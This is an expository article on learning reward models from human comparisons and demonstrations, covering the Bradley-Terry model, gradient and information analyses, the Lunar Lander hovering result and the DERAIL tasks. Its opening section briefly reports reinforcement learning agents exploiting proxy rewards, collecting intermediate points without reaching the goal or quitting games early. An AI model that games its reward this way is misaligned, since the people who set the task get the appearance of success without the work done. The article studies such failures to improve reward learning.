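# Learning rewards from human comparisons and from demonstrations, and what happens when the learner's behaviour gives people nothing useful to compare

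## How a reward is learned from comparisons and from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high numerical score, called the reward. For example, a robot learning to clean a kitchen table receives an observation many times a second, such as a camera image and the angles of its joints, and responds with an action, which is a set of commands to its motors. It chooses the action using a rule called its policy, which today is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy until its actions earn a high total reward. A clip is a short stretch of what the robot observed and did, such as two seconds of its arm moving over the table.

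Someone has to supply that reward. For the table robot, it would have to be a formula over pixels and joint angles. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives table cleaning and egg scrambling as tasks for which it is unclear how to write such a formula. A simple formula that roughly captures the intent often fails once an agent optimises it. For example, a point for every crumb that vanishes from the camera image would also reward the robot for sweeping crumbs onto the floor. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists agents that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal and agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. Such failures occur partly because a reward for success alone comes too rarely for an agent to learn from. Designers therefore add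 points for behaviour that usually accompanies success, and an agent can then earn those points without succeeding.

The alternative is to learn the reward from people. A person can watch two clips and say which is better, or can perform the task while the machine records a demonstration. Either kind of data can be used to train a reward model, a network that scores behaviour, and the policy then learns to maximise that score. Work on learning rewards from demonstrations goes back at least to 2000, and two groups independently introduced learning from comparisons in 2011. The 2017 paper scaled learning from comparisons up to deep neural networks, and the method later became a standard part of training language models, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback.

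Demonstrations come from someone who can do the task, at least roughly, whereas the clips that people compare usually come from the agent. If a robot has never picked up a cloth, people comparing its clips cannot indicate that wiping is better than not wiping. How serious this problem is depends on how a single comparison changes the reward model.

### The comparison loop

Having a person score every action would take far too much human time for agents that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so Christiano and colleagues asked people about less than 1% of the agent's behaviour and used a reward model to score the rest.

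At first, the policy acts more or less at random in its environment. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the sum of the rewards that the reward model predicts. Meanwhile, the software shows a person pairs of clips from the policy's recent behaviour, each clip one to two seconds long. Each pair is called a query, and the person's answer is called a comparison. The person can prefer either clip, call them equally good, or decline to compare them. In the 2017 experiments, most of the people were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, and they took three to five seconds to answer an average query. The software then fits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far, the policy trains on the revised rewards, and the next clips are taken from its new behaviour.

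These processes run in parallel, so policy training never pauses for an answer. The reward therefore keeps changing while the policy trains on it, so the method uses reinforcement learning algorithms that can handle such changes. Early comparisons also affect later queries, because they shape the reward, the reward shapes the policy, and the software draws the next pair from the policy's behaviour.

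### From answers to a reward

A person says "the left one" and gives no number. To get from such answers to a reward, the learner needs an assumption about how people choose. Write $R_1$ for the reward model's scores summed over clip 1, and $R_2$ for the same sum over clip 2. The usual assumption is that the person prefers clip 1 with probability

$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

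This is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. $P$ is one half if the two clips score the same, about 73% if clip 1 scores one point higher, and about 95% if it scores three points higher. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes in its derivation that only the difference between the scores matters. Adding ten points to every clip's score would change no prediction, so comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled their rewards to an average of zero before training on them.

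When people sometimes choose the worse of two clips, and do so more often on close calls, the frequency of their errors indicates how much better one clip is than the other. We could learn only the order of the clips from their answers if they always chose the better one.

Fitting the reward model means making its predictions agree with the answers. Let the label $\mu$ be 1 if the person preferred clip 1, 0 if the person preferred clip 2, and one half for a tie. The cross-entropy loss for one comparison is

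$$L = -\big[\mu \log P + (1 - \mu)\log(1 - P)\big]$$

The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the answer the person gave, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. People sometimes make mistakes even on easy pairs, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This replaces $P$ with $0.9P + 0.05$, which stays between 5% and 95%. An answer that contradicts a confident prediction then changes the model only a little, because the answer may have been random.

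*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons and under the model's assumptions, the estimated reward converges to the real one up to an additive constant. But there is no particular reason why people's preferences should follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when they don't, the best-fitting reward depends on which behaviour the clips came from. Two teams could therefore collect unlimited answers from the same people and still end up with different rewards because their agents had behaved differently.

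### When a query teaches little

Training changes the weights of the reward model, written $\theta$, in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient of the loss gives that direction, and for a single comparison it takes three lines to work out. Differentiating the loss with respect to $P$ gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial P} = \frac{P - \mu}{P(1 - P)}$$

and differentiating $P$ with respect to the difference $R_1 - R_2$ gives $P(1 - P)$. The product of the two is simply $P - \mu$. By the chain rule,

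$$\nabla_\theta L = (P - \mu)\,\big(\nabla_\theta R_1 - \nabla_\theta R_2\big)$$

One factor is the prediction error, and the other is the difference in how the two clips' scores respond to changes in the weights. If either is close to zero, the comparison barely changes the reward model.

This can happen when the model already predicts the answer. If $P$ is 0.98 and the person prefers clip 1, the error is 0.02, and another fifty comparisons of the same kind would add very little.

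Clips that are nearly alike also produce a small update, through the other factor, because their gradients almost cancel. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, measured this in reward models for language models, which compare two written replies to the same prompt instead of two clips. They grouped pairs with nearly identical prediction errors and found that the gradient still grew with the distance between the network's internal representations of the two replies. Updates were weakest on reasoning problems, where a correct program may differ from a wrong one by a single mistake. A person can clearly prefer one reply in such a pair, so the small gradient reflects the network's failure to tell the replies apart. Rescaling the loss to compensate raised accuracy on the reasoning part of a standard test by more than 5%. A robot's clips, by contrast, are often alike because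 the robot did the same thing in both.

A query can also have a large prediction error, two quite different clips, and still contribute nothing on the point that matters, because neither clip contains the behaviour at issue. The gradient involves the reward model's output on these two clips and on nothing else. Suppose clip 3 shows the robot wiping the table, and nobody has ever compared it with anything. After one small training step of size $\eta$, its score changes by approximately

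$$\Delta R_3 \approx -\eta\,(P - \mu)\,\big(\nabla_\theta R_1 - \nabla_\theta R_2\big)\cdot\nabla_\theta R_3$$

If the reward model were a table with a separate entry for every situation, and clip 3 shared no entries with the other two, this change would be exactly zero. A neural network uses the same weights for many situations, so the score of wiping does change, depending on how similarly the network processes wiping and each of the two arm movements. Whether this generalisation moves the score in the right direction is partly luck. The same problem arises when a spacecraft hovers and never lands, or an Atari player never reaches a reward, because the clips people compare never show what they most want.

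A person may be unable to say which of two clips is better even when the clips differ a lot, perhaps because both show an arm flailing in the air. In the 2017 loop, the software drops any pair the person marks as incomparable, so the time spent watching it produces no data. If the person marks a tie, the software keeps the pair with a label of one half. This label helps train the model if the model had predicted a clear winner, and Christiano and colleagues considered ties useful as long as they are not too common. If the interface forces a choice and the person picks at random, the labels also average one half, so over many such queries they move the two scores closer together, though each answer is very noisy.

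*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) built these habits into synthetic labellers, programs that answer queries in place of a person. They consult the true reward, the task's built-in score, which the learner never sees. One version discards a query when both clips score below a threshold, on the reasoning that a person who sees no desired behaviour in either would rather not choose. Others declare a tie when the scores are close, give more weight to the end of a clip, or flip one answer in ten. *B-Pref* also describes why a person can teach the learner little at the start of training. A policy that acts at random visits few kinds of situation and does nothing coherent in them, so the queries resemble one another.

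### How much an answer can tell

The gradient describes what one training step does to one network. A more general measure asks how much an answer would change the learner's beliefs, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the various rewards the person might have in mind. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, used the mutual information between the unknown reward $\omega$ and the answer $q$ to a query $Q$:

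$$I(\omega; q \mid Q) = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[H(q \mid \omega, Q)\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, which is 0 for a certain outcome and 1 for a fair coin. The term $H(q \mid Q)$ is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The term after the minus sign is the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew the person's reward, averaged over the candidates, and it represents the person's own hesitation. A query is informative when the difference is large, which happens when the candidate rewards predict different answers and a person holding any one of them would answer with confidence.

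A comparison can yield at most one bit of information, as *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) notes, because a two-way answer has an entropy of at most one bit. Most comparisons yield less, and the yield tends to fall as the learner's knowledge grows. If half of the candidate rewards favour each clip and people answer correctly nine times in ten, a comparison yields about 0.53 bits. If the learner is already 99% sure of the answer, the comparison yields at most 0.08 bits.

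Bıyık and colleagues give an example that shows why the formula has to account for the person's uncertainty. A robot is learning how fast it should move, and starts by treating every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. To split the range in half, it asks a person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. The person can't see the difference, so their answer is close to a coin flip under every candidate reward. The two entropies therefore nearly cancel, and the query provides almost no information. An older criterion, volume removal, favours the query expected to eliminate the most candidate rewards, but it does not rule out uninformative queries like this one. Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the same clip twice maximizes the volume removal criterion, even though that query has the lowest mutual information.

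*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) still selects queries by mutual information, but adds a separate weight for each feature of the behaviour to the model of the person. A weight of zero means the person ignored that feature when answering, so the answer counts as no evidence about it.

Such a criterion is limited in two ways in what it can do about missing behaviour. The first is that it counts information about any part of the reward equally. A person's choice between two swings of the robot's arm might give nearly a full bit of information about how much they dislike jerky motion, and none about wiping. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) discusses a similar objection, that reducing uncertainty about all the reward's parameters may be the wrong aim if the purpose is something else.

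The other, more basic limit is that the learner can only ask about clips that exist. In practice it scores a pool of candidate pairs and asks about the best, so if no clip in the pool shows the cloth touching the table, no scoring method will find one. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), the learner scores each pair by its mutual information, estimated from an ensemble (a set of reward models fitted separately to the data) or from random variations of a single model. Christiano and colleagues used a simpler method. They drew many pairs from the agent's latest behaviour and asked the person about the ones on which the members of their ensemble disagreed most. They called this method crude, and in some tasks it did harm.

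### Learning from demonstrations

A demonstration puts such a clip into the data directly. The simplest way to use it is behavioural cloning, which involves no reward and trains the policy by supervised learning to copy the demonstrator's action in each situation. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, cite a small drone that learned to fly along forest trails from images recorded by a hiker's cameras and labelled with the direction the hiker took. The weakness of cloning is that errors compound. A slightly wrong action leads to a situation the demonstrator never met, where the policy is less accurate, so its next action is worse too.

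DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) addresses this by letting the learner act and then collecting the demonstrator's actions for the situations the learner reached. Retraining on the enlarged dataset teaches the policy how to recover, but the demonstrator must stay available throughout training.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is close to optimal. Most methods start from a random policy, compare its behaviour with the demonstrations, estimate a reward that favours the demonstrations, train a policy on that reward, and repeat until the policy behaves similarly to the demonstrations. Each round requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem, so the method takes a lot of computation. But because the learner practises in the environment, it drifts less from the demonstrated behaviour than a policy trained by cloning.

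Adversarial imitation learns a policy from demonstrations without fully recovering a reward. It trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's actions from the agent's, and trains the policy to produce actions that the classifier labels as the demonstrator's. The best-known version is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), published in 2016.

### One formula for both

Inverse reinforcement learning and the comparison loop look like separate techniques. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that both can rest on a single assumption. A person who gives feedback chooses one option from a set, and chooses better options with exponentially higher probability. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of options and $r(c)$ the reward of the behaviour that option $c$ stands for, the probability of the choice $c^*$ is

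$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(c^*)}}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta\, r(c)}}$$

$\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At $\beta = 0$ every choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the person comes closer to always picking the best option. For a comparison, $\mathcal{C}$ contains the two clips on the screen, and with $\beta = 1$ the formula is the Bradley-Terry model again. For a demonstration, $\mathcal{C}$ contains every behaviour the demonstrator could have produced. On this view, the demonstrator chooses from this set without ever seeing it listed.

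Much of the practical difference comes from the size of the set of options. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which an agent has to reach a goal in a room with a rug. The unknown reward has three parts: whether to avoid the rug, whether to keep it clean, and whether to reach the goal. In their comparison, one path crosses the rug and the other goes round it. Choosing the path round the rug rules out every reward under which walking on the rug is good, but gives no evidence about the goal, because both paths end there. Demonstrating that path counts as choosing it over all other paths, including those that stop short of the goal and those that graze the edge of the rug, so it gives evidence about all three parts. A choice among $N$ options can carry up to $\log_2 N$ bits of information, which is about ten bits for a thousand options and one bit for a comparison.

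The gradient shows the same thing from the side of training. For a demonstration $d$, the gradient of the negative log-probability is

$$\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\nabla_\theta r(c)\big] - \nabla_\theta r(d)\Big)$$

where the average runs over all options, weighted by the probability that the current reward model gives them. A training step raises the score of what the demonstrator did and lowers the score of whatever the model currently favours. If the demonstrator wiped the table, the gradient of the score for wiping is in the sum, and the reward model no longer has to get there by generalisation.

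This advantage depends on a guess about what else the person could have done. A comparison specifies the options the person chose between, but a demonstration doesn't, so the learner has to assume them. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong assumption can lead to a worse reward. For example, someone who steers the robot with a clumsy joystick will wipe in jerks. If the learner assumes that the person could have wiped smoothly, it will infer that they prefer jerky wiping.

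The sum over all possible behaviours is also hard to compute. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) observe in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* that this difficulty arises when the space of behaviour is very large and the reward is not a simple linear formula, which covers most practical problems. They instead treat a demonstration as preferred to whatever the agent does, now or later in training. The options are then behaviours the learner has recorded, and a demonstration is close to a large batch of comparisons in which one side came from a person.

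The usual argument for comparisons is that they require no skill at the task. Zhang and colleagues liken the person judging to a sports coach, who can correct an athlete without being able to match the athlete's performance. Nobody can give demonstrations for some machines, and Christiano and colleagues mention robots with many joints and a body unlike a human one. Comparisons also let the learner surpass the person teaching it, because people can recognise and prefer behaviour better than their own, whereas inverse reinforcement learning struggles to outperform the person it learns from. Kaufmann and colleagues add that many different rewards can explain the same demonstration, and that people often do not demonstrate what they would want a machine to do.

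Demonstrations are useful because they contain behaviour the agent has not found. A learner can use both demonstrations and comparisons. If each piece of feedback is independent given the reward, the learner can multiply the probabilities from the formula and work out which kind of feedback would be more informative at a given moment. When Jeon and colleagues ran this calculation, demonstrations were more informative early, when the learner knew little about the reward, and comparisons were more informative later, for fine adjustment. They report this only for the environments they tested, and the calculation assumes that people choose as the formula describes.

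## The Lunar Lander policy that hovered instead of landing

Rahtz, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design*, trained policies to land a simulated spacecraft using 15 minutes of a person's time. When the person compared clips of the policy's flying, one of three training runs produced a policy that could land. In the other two, the spacecraft hovered. When the person instead steered the spacecraft down by choosing between short simulated manoeuvres, all three runs succeeded, and the policies landed in more than 90% of attempts.

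The successful method and the one that failed both used the same technique to fit a reward model to comparisons, so the result isn't simply a win for demonstrations over comparisons. A more important difference was who had produced the behaviour that the person compared.

### The game

Lunar Lander is a simple two-dimensional video game that researchers often use to test reinforcement learning. Each attempt, called an episode, starts with a spacecraft at the top of the screen, and the player has to set it down gently between two flags. The game's current documentation, Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, lists four actions: firing the main engine, the left engine or the right engine, and doing nothing. The policy receives eight numbers describing the craft's position, velocity, angle and rate of turn, and whether each of its two legs is touching the ground.

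People find the craft hard to fly. It starts with a random push, and its movement in low gravity is difficult to predict. The player has to tilt it to move sideways, and can easily tilt it too far and lose control. *Embodiment Adaptation from Interactive Trajectory Preferences* cites earlier work in which people who steered with the arrow keys tended to fail. Good demonstrations are therefore hard to get, although almost anyone can recognise a good landing.

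The rules allow a craft to hover until the episode reaches its maximum length, which the Farama Foundation gives as 1,000 steps. Fuel is unlimited, and an episode ends early only if the craft crashes, leaves the screen or comes to rest. The game's built-in score discourages hovering. It deducts 0.3 points for every step in which the main engine fires and adds 100 for a safe landing, so a craft that hovered for a whole episode with its main engine on half the time would lose 150 points for fuel use. But a reward learned from people's answers includes a fuel penalty only if those answers reflect one.

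### Steering by choosing between short futures

Rahtz and colleagues wanted to give the user controls that were easier to use than the lander's engines. Each control, which they call a primitive, is a small policy with a single skill. When the user chooses a primitive, its policy runs for a fixed number of steps.

To create one, the user browses videos of earlier episodes and marks roughly 400 frames as showing or not showing some useful state, such as level flight. A neural network learns from these frames to estimate the probability that the craft is in that state. This probability is the reward for training a new policy, which learns to reach the state and stay there.

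Making four primitives took about an hour. The earliest videos showed only random flying, but the user found moments in them when the craft was level and slow, which became the "stabilise" primitive, and moments when the engine was off, which became "drop". The stabilise policy sometimes drifted to one side, so the user marked examples of this drift and trained two more primitives, "fly left" and "fly right", to reproduce it.

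Stabilise is close to a hover, because its reward is highest when the craft is level and barely moving. Rahtz and colleagues included drop so that the craft could then descend to the surface. So before the 15 minutes began, a person had already supplied the manoeuvre that a hovering policy lacks.

The user demonstrates a landing by choosing among simulated outcomes instead of using the engine controls. The interface simulates all four primitives from the craft's current state and shows a short video of each result, called a rollout. The user picks the best one, the game jumps to the end of that rollout, and the interface simulates the next four. This requires a simulator that can restart repeatedly from the same state, which a real spacecraft can't do. With this interface, the user landed in the target zone in 80% of demonstrations.

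Each choice yields three comparisons, between the chosen rollout and each of the three rejected ones. Rahtz and colleagues fitted a reward model to these comparisons using the method Christiano and colleagues had introduced two years earlier, then trained the final policy on it. They had first tried behavioural cloning, but the cloned policies often flew significantly worse than the demonstrations. They were surprised that combining cloning with the comparisons also worked less well than the comparisons alone.

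### Fifteen minutes for each method

The experiment compared this method with two existing ones, DAgger and the comparison loop, and each method got 15 minutes of human time. The comparison loop used clips drawn at random from the policy's flying during training.

| Method | What the person did | Who did the flying | Result over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between primitives | Steered eight episodes | The person, using the primitives | All three runs succeeded, landing in over 90% of episodes |
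| Comparing clips | Compared randomly chosen clips | The policy in training | One run succeeded, and two hovered |
| DAgger | Supplied actions to copy | The learner, with the person's corrections | Landed, but often by crashing or off target |

In every run, eight demonstrated episodes were enough for the primitives method, which then trained for about 90 minutes without a person. The trained policies landed more often than the user had in the demonstrations. This was possible because the reward model learned which manoeuvres the user preferred and did not have to treat everything in a demonstration as correct. When no rollout is good, the user still picks the least bad one, and that choice is a valid comparison.

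Unlike the hovering policies, DAgger learned to come down, so its data clearly covered the final descent, but it landed badly. Rahtz and colleagues describe DAgger as more robust than comparing clips, meaning that its runs ended more alike, though it performed worse than their own method. Its poor performance is consistent with how hard the craft is to fly, since a learner that copies actions needs someone who can choose good ones.

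Rahtz and colleagues say the policy hovered in the two failed runs because it did not produce clips that would have let the user give informative preferences. They did not publish the queries or count how many showed a touchdown, so this explanation rests on what they saw while running the experiment.

### How a hover can sustain itself

We can infer what probably happened from the rules of the game and the way the comparison loop works, though no published record confirms it.

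At first, the policy fires the lander's engines at random, and the lander tumbles and crashes. By chance, a few clips show it slow and level for a second or two. A person comparing one of these clips with a crash will probably, and sensibly, prefer the steady one. The reward model then gives slow, level flight a high score, and the policy learns to fly this way more often, until the lander hovers.

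From then on, if the software draws clips evenly from recent flying, most of them will show a hover, because a crash ends an episode early while a hover lasts for the full 1,000 steps. The person compares one hover with another and either can't choose or picks the one that wobbles less. Neither answer helps the network learn whether the craft should touch the ground. The reward it predicts for touching down is still whatever its generalisation happened to produce, and the policy gets no training signal to change.

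A calculation with the information measure from the previous section shows how much is missing. Suppose the learner considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under one, the person prefers landing to hovering. Under the other, the person wants the craft to stay in the air. If a query shows a landing next to a hover, the first hypothesis predicts that the person will choose the landing with probability 0.95, and the second predicts 0.05. The average prediction is 0.5, so before the answer arrives the learner is maximally uncertain. Writing $H(p)$ for the entropy of a two-way answer with probability $p$, the query carries

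$$I = H(0.5) - H(0.95) = 1 - 0.29 \approx 0.71 \text{ bits}$$

For two hovers that look equally good, both hypotheses predict a coin flip:

$$I = H(0.5) - H(0.5) = 0 \text{ bits}$$

The result is still zero if one hover is steadier and the person would choose it nine times in ten, because both hypotheses predict that too. It is also zero for a crash next to a hover if both hypotheses predict that the person will prefer the hover. A thousand such answers could teach the learner a lot about wobbling and crashing but leave it at 50% on landing. A single answer in favour of a landing would take it to 95%, and a second independent one to 99.7%.

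Whether a run succeeds can then depend on chance. At the pace of the 2017 contractors, a person can answer 180 to 300 queries in 15 minutes. Suppose that one clip in a thousand shows a successful touchdown and that the person answers 240 queries with randomly drawn clips. The probability that at least one query pairs a touchdown with a clip that lacks one is about 38%. If one clip in a hundred shows a touchdown, the probability is about 99%. The touchdown rates are invented, but they show how a few lucky landings early in training could make the difference between a run that succeeds and one that hovers.

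Summing reward over an episode may have made the problem worse. Comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, which matters when the policy influences how long an episode lasts. For example, if hovering scores 0.1 per step, a full 1,000-step episode of hovering earns 100. A craft that lands after 300 steps has earned only 30, so the landing itself must score more than 70 to beat hovering. Rescaling rewards to an average of zero, as Christiano and colleagues did, would not remove this effect early in training, because crashes would still pull the average down and leave hovering with a positive score.

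A weakness of the reconstruction is that two hovers can differ in height, so a person who always prefers the lower one could teach the policy to descend until it touches the ground. These answers carry no information about landing under the two hypotheses above, but a neural network might still generalise from "lower is better" to landing. The failed runs show only that this did not happen within 15 minutes.

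*Landing the Lunar Lander with Human Feedback*, a blog post by Rapidata, which sells human labelling, describes an agent that learned to land slowly and consistently from comparisons of its own clips. Rapidata used 4,300 labels, which would take one person between three and a half and six hours at the pace of the 2017 contractors. The post also mentions that the craft hovers above the ground when it descends too slowly. The result suggests that a policy can get past hovering without anyone demonstrating a landing. It is weak evidence about how reliably the method works, because it is a vendor's account of what appears to be a single run and gives no success rate.

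The wording of the question may have helped. Rapidata asked people which rocket was "more likely to land on the legs slowly and without being tilted in flight". Annotators could answer this even when neither clip showed a landing, by judging which craft looked more likely to land well. They also had to practise on seven example pairs before their answers counted.

### Comparisons on both sides

The reward model in the winning method was trained on pairs of rollouts with a label for the better one, just as in the hovering runs. It was not trained to copy the user. When Rahtz and colleagues cloned the demonstrations instead, the results were worse. Steering was a good way to obtain the right behaviour, but on this evidence, comparisons were a better way to learn from that behaviour than cloning.

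The behaviour in those pairs was very different, though. A user who steers an episode to the ground has to make choices all the way down, so the comparisons cover the last few metres of the flight, which the hovering policies never reached. Rahtz and colleagues note that in earlier work on preferences, the user has little control over exploration and therefore over what kind of information they can supply. Their interface lets the user do the exploring for the learner.

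All four rollouts also start from the same state, so any difference between them comes from the manoeuvre. Two clips drawn at random from training may start with the craft at different heights and speeds, which may affect the person's preference. A choice among four rollouts can also give up to two bits of information, twice the maximum from a single comparison.

Rahtz and colleagues did not test these differences separately. It would have been useful to have the person compare random clips of the four primitives, with nobody steering. If the resulting policies had landed, varied behaviour would have been enough; otherwise, the steering or the shared starting points would have mattered more.

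Choosing clips better might have helped the comparison loop too, provided that the policy occasionally touched down. This version picked clips at random, which made it a simpler baseline than the 2017 method. That method used an ensemble whose predictions might well have differed on a rare touchdown, causing the clip to be shown to the person.

### What three runs per method can establish

The headline result is three successes in three runs for one method against one in three for the other. If the methods were equally good, two failures among the six runs would both fall to the same method 40% of the time. This is the two-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables of counts, and it is far above the usual threshold of 0.05. With three runs per method, even three successes against none would give only p = 0.1. Nine runs per method with the same success rates would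 have given p = 0.009.

Comparing clips succeeded in only one of three runs, so its success rate is almost unknown. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%. The experiment is better evidence that hovering can happen than of how often it happens, because two independent runs failed in the same recognisable way and the explanation is plausible.

The way human time was matched also favours the new method. The 15 minutes exclude the hour that the user spent making the primitives, which involved labelling about 1,600 frames. In total, the winning method used about 75 minutes of human time and the others used 15. The experiment used the primitives for only one task; excluding the hour would be easier to defend if they had served many. A fairer test would have given the comparison loop the full 75 minutes, enough for 900 to 1,500 queries at the earlier pace.

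*An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design* also has smaller limitations. It is a workshop paper with one case study, on a game simple enough that the user could work out in advance which four skills the agent would need. It presents the interface as a tool for non-technical users but doesn't report testing it with any.

### Landers trained on other agents' clips

Seven years later, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) did train successful landers from comparisons, in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They wanted the clips to show varied behaviour, so they took them from agents they had trained on a range of reward functions. Some of these agents landed on the pad and others crashed. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of clips and chose the better one in each, without seeing any scores. The learner's own policy did not exist yet, so it could not limit what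 the labeller saw.

The reward model was a weighted sum of eight features of the flight, and comparisons had to supply only the weights. The features include the change in distance to the pad, the use of each engine, crashing and landing safely. For a model of this kind, the gradient from the previous section becomes

$$\nabla_w L = (P - \mu)\,(f_1 - f_2)$$

where $w$ is the list of weights and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the feature totals of the two clips. The weight on safe landing can change only if one clip contains a safe landing and the other does not. If every clip had shown a hover, this weight would have kept the random value it started with. With landings in the data, a few comparisons are enough to give it the right sign, and it came out positive in every reward they learned.

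The study compared the standard cross-entropy loss with a new one called Soft-TAC. The name comes from the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which measures how well a reward agrees with a person's choices on a scale from −1 to 1. With $y = 1$ if the person preferred clip 1 and $y = -1$ otherwise, the new loss for one comparison is

$$L = 1 - y\tanh(G_1 - G_2)$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the total rewards of the two clips. The hyperbolic tangent flattens out at −1 and 1, so an answer that contradicts a confident prediction has almost no effect on the weights. Under cross-entropy, such an answer keeps pulling hard, which does harm if the answer was a mistake.

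Muslimani and colleagues made ten runs with each loss, learning a new reward and training a new policy each time. Policies trained with Soft-TAC landed on the pad in 70% of test flights on average, with a standard error of 12 percentage points. Those trained with cross-entropy did so in 50%, with a standard error of 17 points. The difference was not statistically significant. Policies trained on the game's built-in reward always landed on the pad.

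The cross-entropy average of one half comes from five runs that landed on the pad every time and five that never did. This follows from the standard error, which Muslimani and colleagues give more exactly as 0.1667, the largest value possible for ten success rates with that mean. The failed runs never landed safely outside the pad either, so their craft must have crashed, left the screen or stayed in the air, though the study does not report which. All ten runs had learned from the same 148 answers, so clips that contain landings did not make the runs end alike.

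The ten cross-entropy rewards fit the labeller's choices better than the built-in reward did, yet half of them produced no landings. Their TAC scores were between 0.80 and 0.85, or agreement on roughly 90 to 93% of pairs, compared with 0.62, or about 81%, for the built-in reward. A poor fit to the comparisons therefore does not explain the failures. The comparisons also did not settle how much to penalise fuel use. The weight on firing the main engine should be negative if fuel matters, but it came out slightly positive in two of the ten cross-entropy rewards and three of the ten Soft-TAC rewards. This weight applies at every step, so even a small error in it adds up over a long hover. The study does not match individual rewards to their success rates, so it is unclear whether this caused any of the failures.

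The labeller's preferences also differed from those in the reconstruction above, where hovering beats crashing. When both craft were going to crash, the labeller preferred the one that crashed quickly, saving fuel, to the one that hovered first. That judgement is possible only if the clips run long enough to show how each flight ends. Clips of one or two seconds, as in the 2017 loop, would show a steady craft and a falling one, and the steady one would look better.

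These results are not a controlled comparison with the 2019 experiment, because the two studies used different reward models, training algorithms and versions of the controls. A reward is also much easier to learn with a ready-made feature for safe landing than with a network that must learn to recognise a landing. But the results do show that comparisons alone can teach a policy to land, at least in some runs, when the clips include landings.

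Writing the reward by hand was no easier. Muslimani and colleagues also asked 11 experienced practitioners to set the eight weights. Of the five who worked without the TAC score as a guide, four produced rewards whose agents never landed on the pad in 125 test flights. One of the four gave 100 points for a safe landing, but also one point for every step with the main engine on and five for every step with a side engine on. A craft that kept both firing would earn more in 17 steps than from a safe landing.

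## Two small tasks on which comparisons and demonstrations fail in turn

A run on Lunar Lander can fail because the clips never showed a landing, the reward model generalised badly, or the policy trained poorly on a sound reward. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduced a suite of tasks small enough to separate such causes. Each task tests one ability, as a unit test checks one function. On Branching, agents that learned from demonstrations did well, but the agent that learned from comparisons often missed the goal. On InitShift, only the agent that learned from comparisons succeeded.

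Freire and colleagues ran each algorithm with 15 different random seeds, for 500,000 timesteps per run. A timestep is one observation and one action. To learn from comparisons, they used an implementation of the 2017 loop with a synthetic labeller. The other algorithms, which included behavioural cloning, inverse reinforcement learning and GAIL, learned from 500,000 timesteps of an optimal expert's behaviour. The suite's scores are scaled so that random actions get 0 and the expert gets 1. They kept most default settings and did no tuning, so their results reflect particular implementations and not the best that each method can do.

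### Ten correct choices in a row

In Branching, the agent walks along a path with ten decision points and chooses between two actions at each. The correct action takes it to the next point, and the wrong one takes it to a dead end, where it stays until the ten-timestep episode ends. The true reward is 1 at the end of the path and 0 everywhere else.

A policy that acts at random makes all ten correct choices with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or once in 1,024 episodes. A run of 500,000 timesteps contains 50,000 episodes, so it would reach the goal about 49 times.

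The labeller sees only a small sample of those episodes. Suppose that each clip is a whole episode drawn at random. A query can show that the goal is good only if exactly one of its clips reaches it, and the probability of that is

$$2 \times \frac{1}{1024} \times \frac{1023}{1024} \approx \frac{1}{512}$$

Among 1,000 queries, about two would qualify, and there is a 14% chance that none would. Freire and colleagues do not report the number of queries or the length of the clips, but shorter clips would make qualifying queries even rarer. A ten-step episode contains six different five-step clips, and only one includes the last step. The documentation for `imitation`, an open-source library of these methods, warns that when fixed-length clips are drawn at random, the beginnings and ends of episodes appear less often than the middle.

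In nearly all the other queries, both clips have a true reward of 0, so the synthetic labeller has no basis for preferring an episode with nine correct choices to one that went wrong at the start. A person who understood the task might well prefer the episode with nine correct choices, just as Rapidata's annotators could judge which craft looked more likely to land. Branching is therefore harder with this labeller than with a helpful person.

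An agent that trains on the true reward also has to find the goal, but it earns the reward every time it gets there. The comparison learner benefits from a success only if the software happens to include that episode in a query. Even one such query may not be enough. Freire and colleagues note that the agent has to find the goal several times before the reward model changes much.

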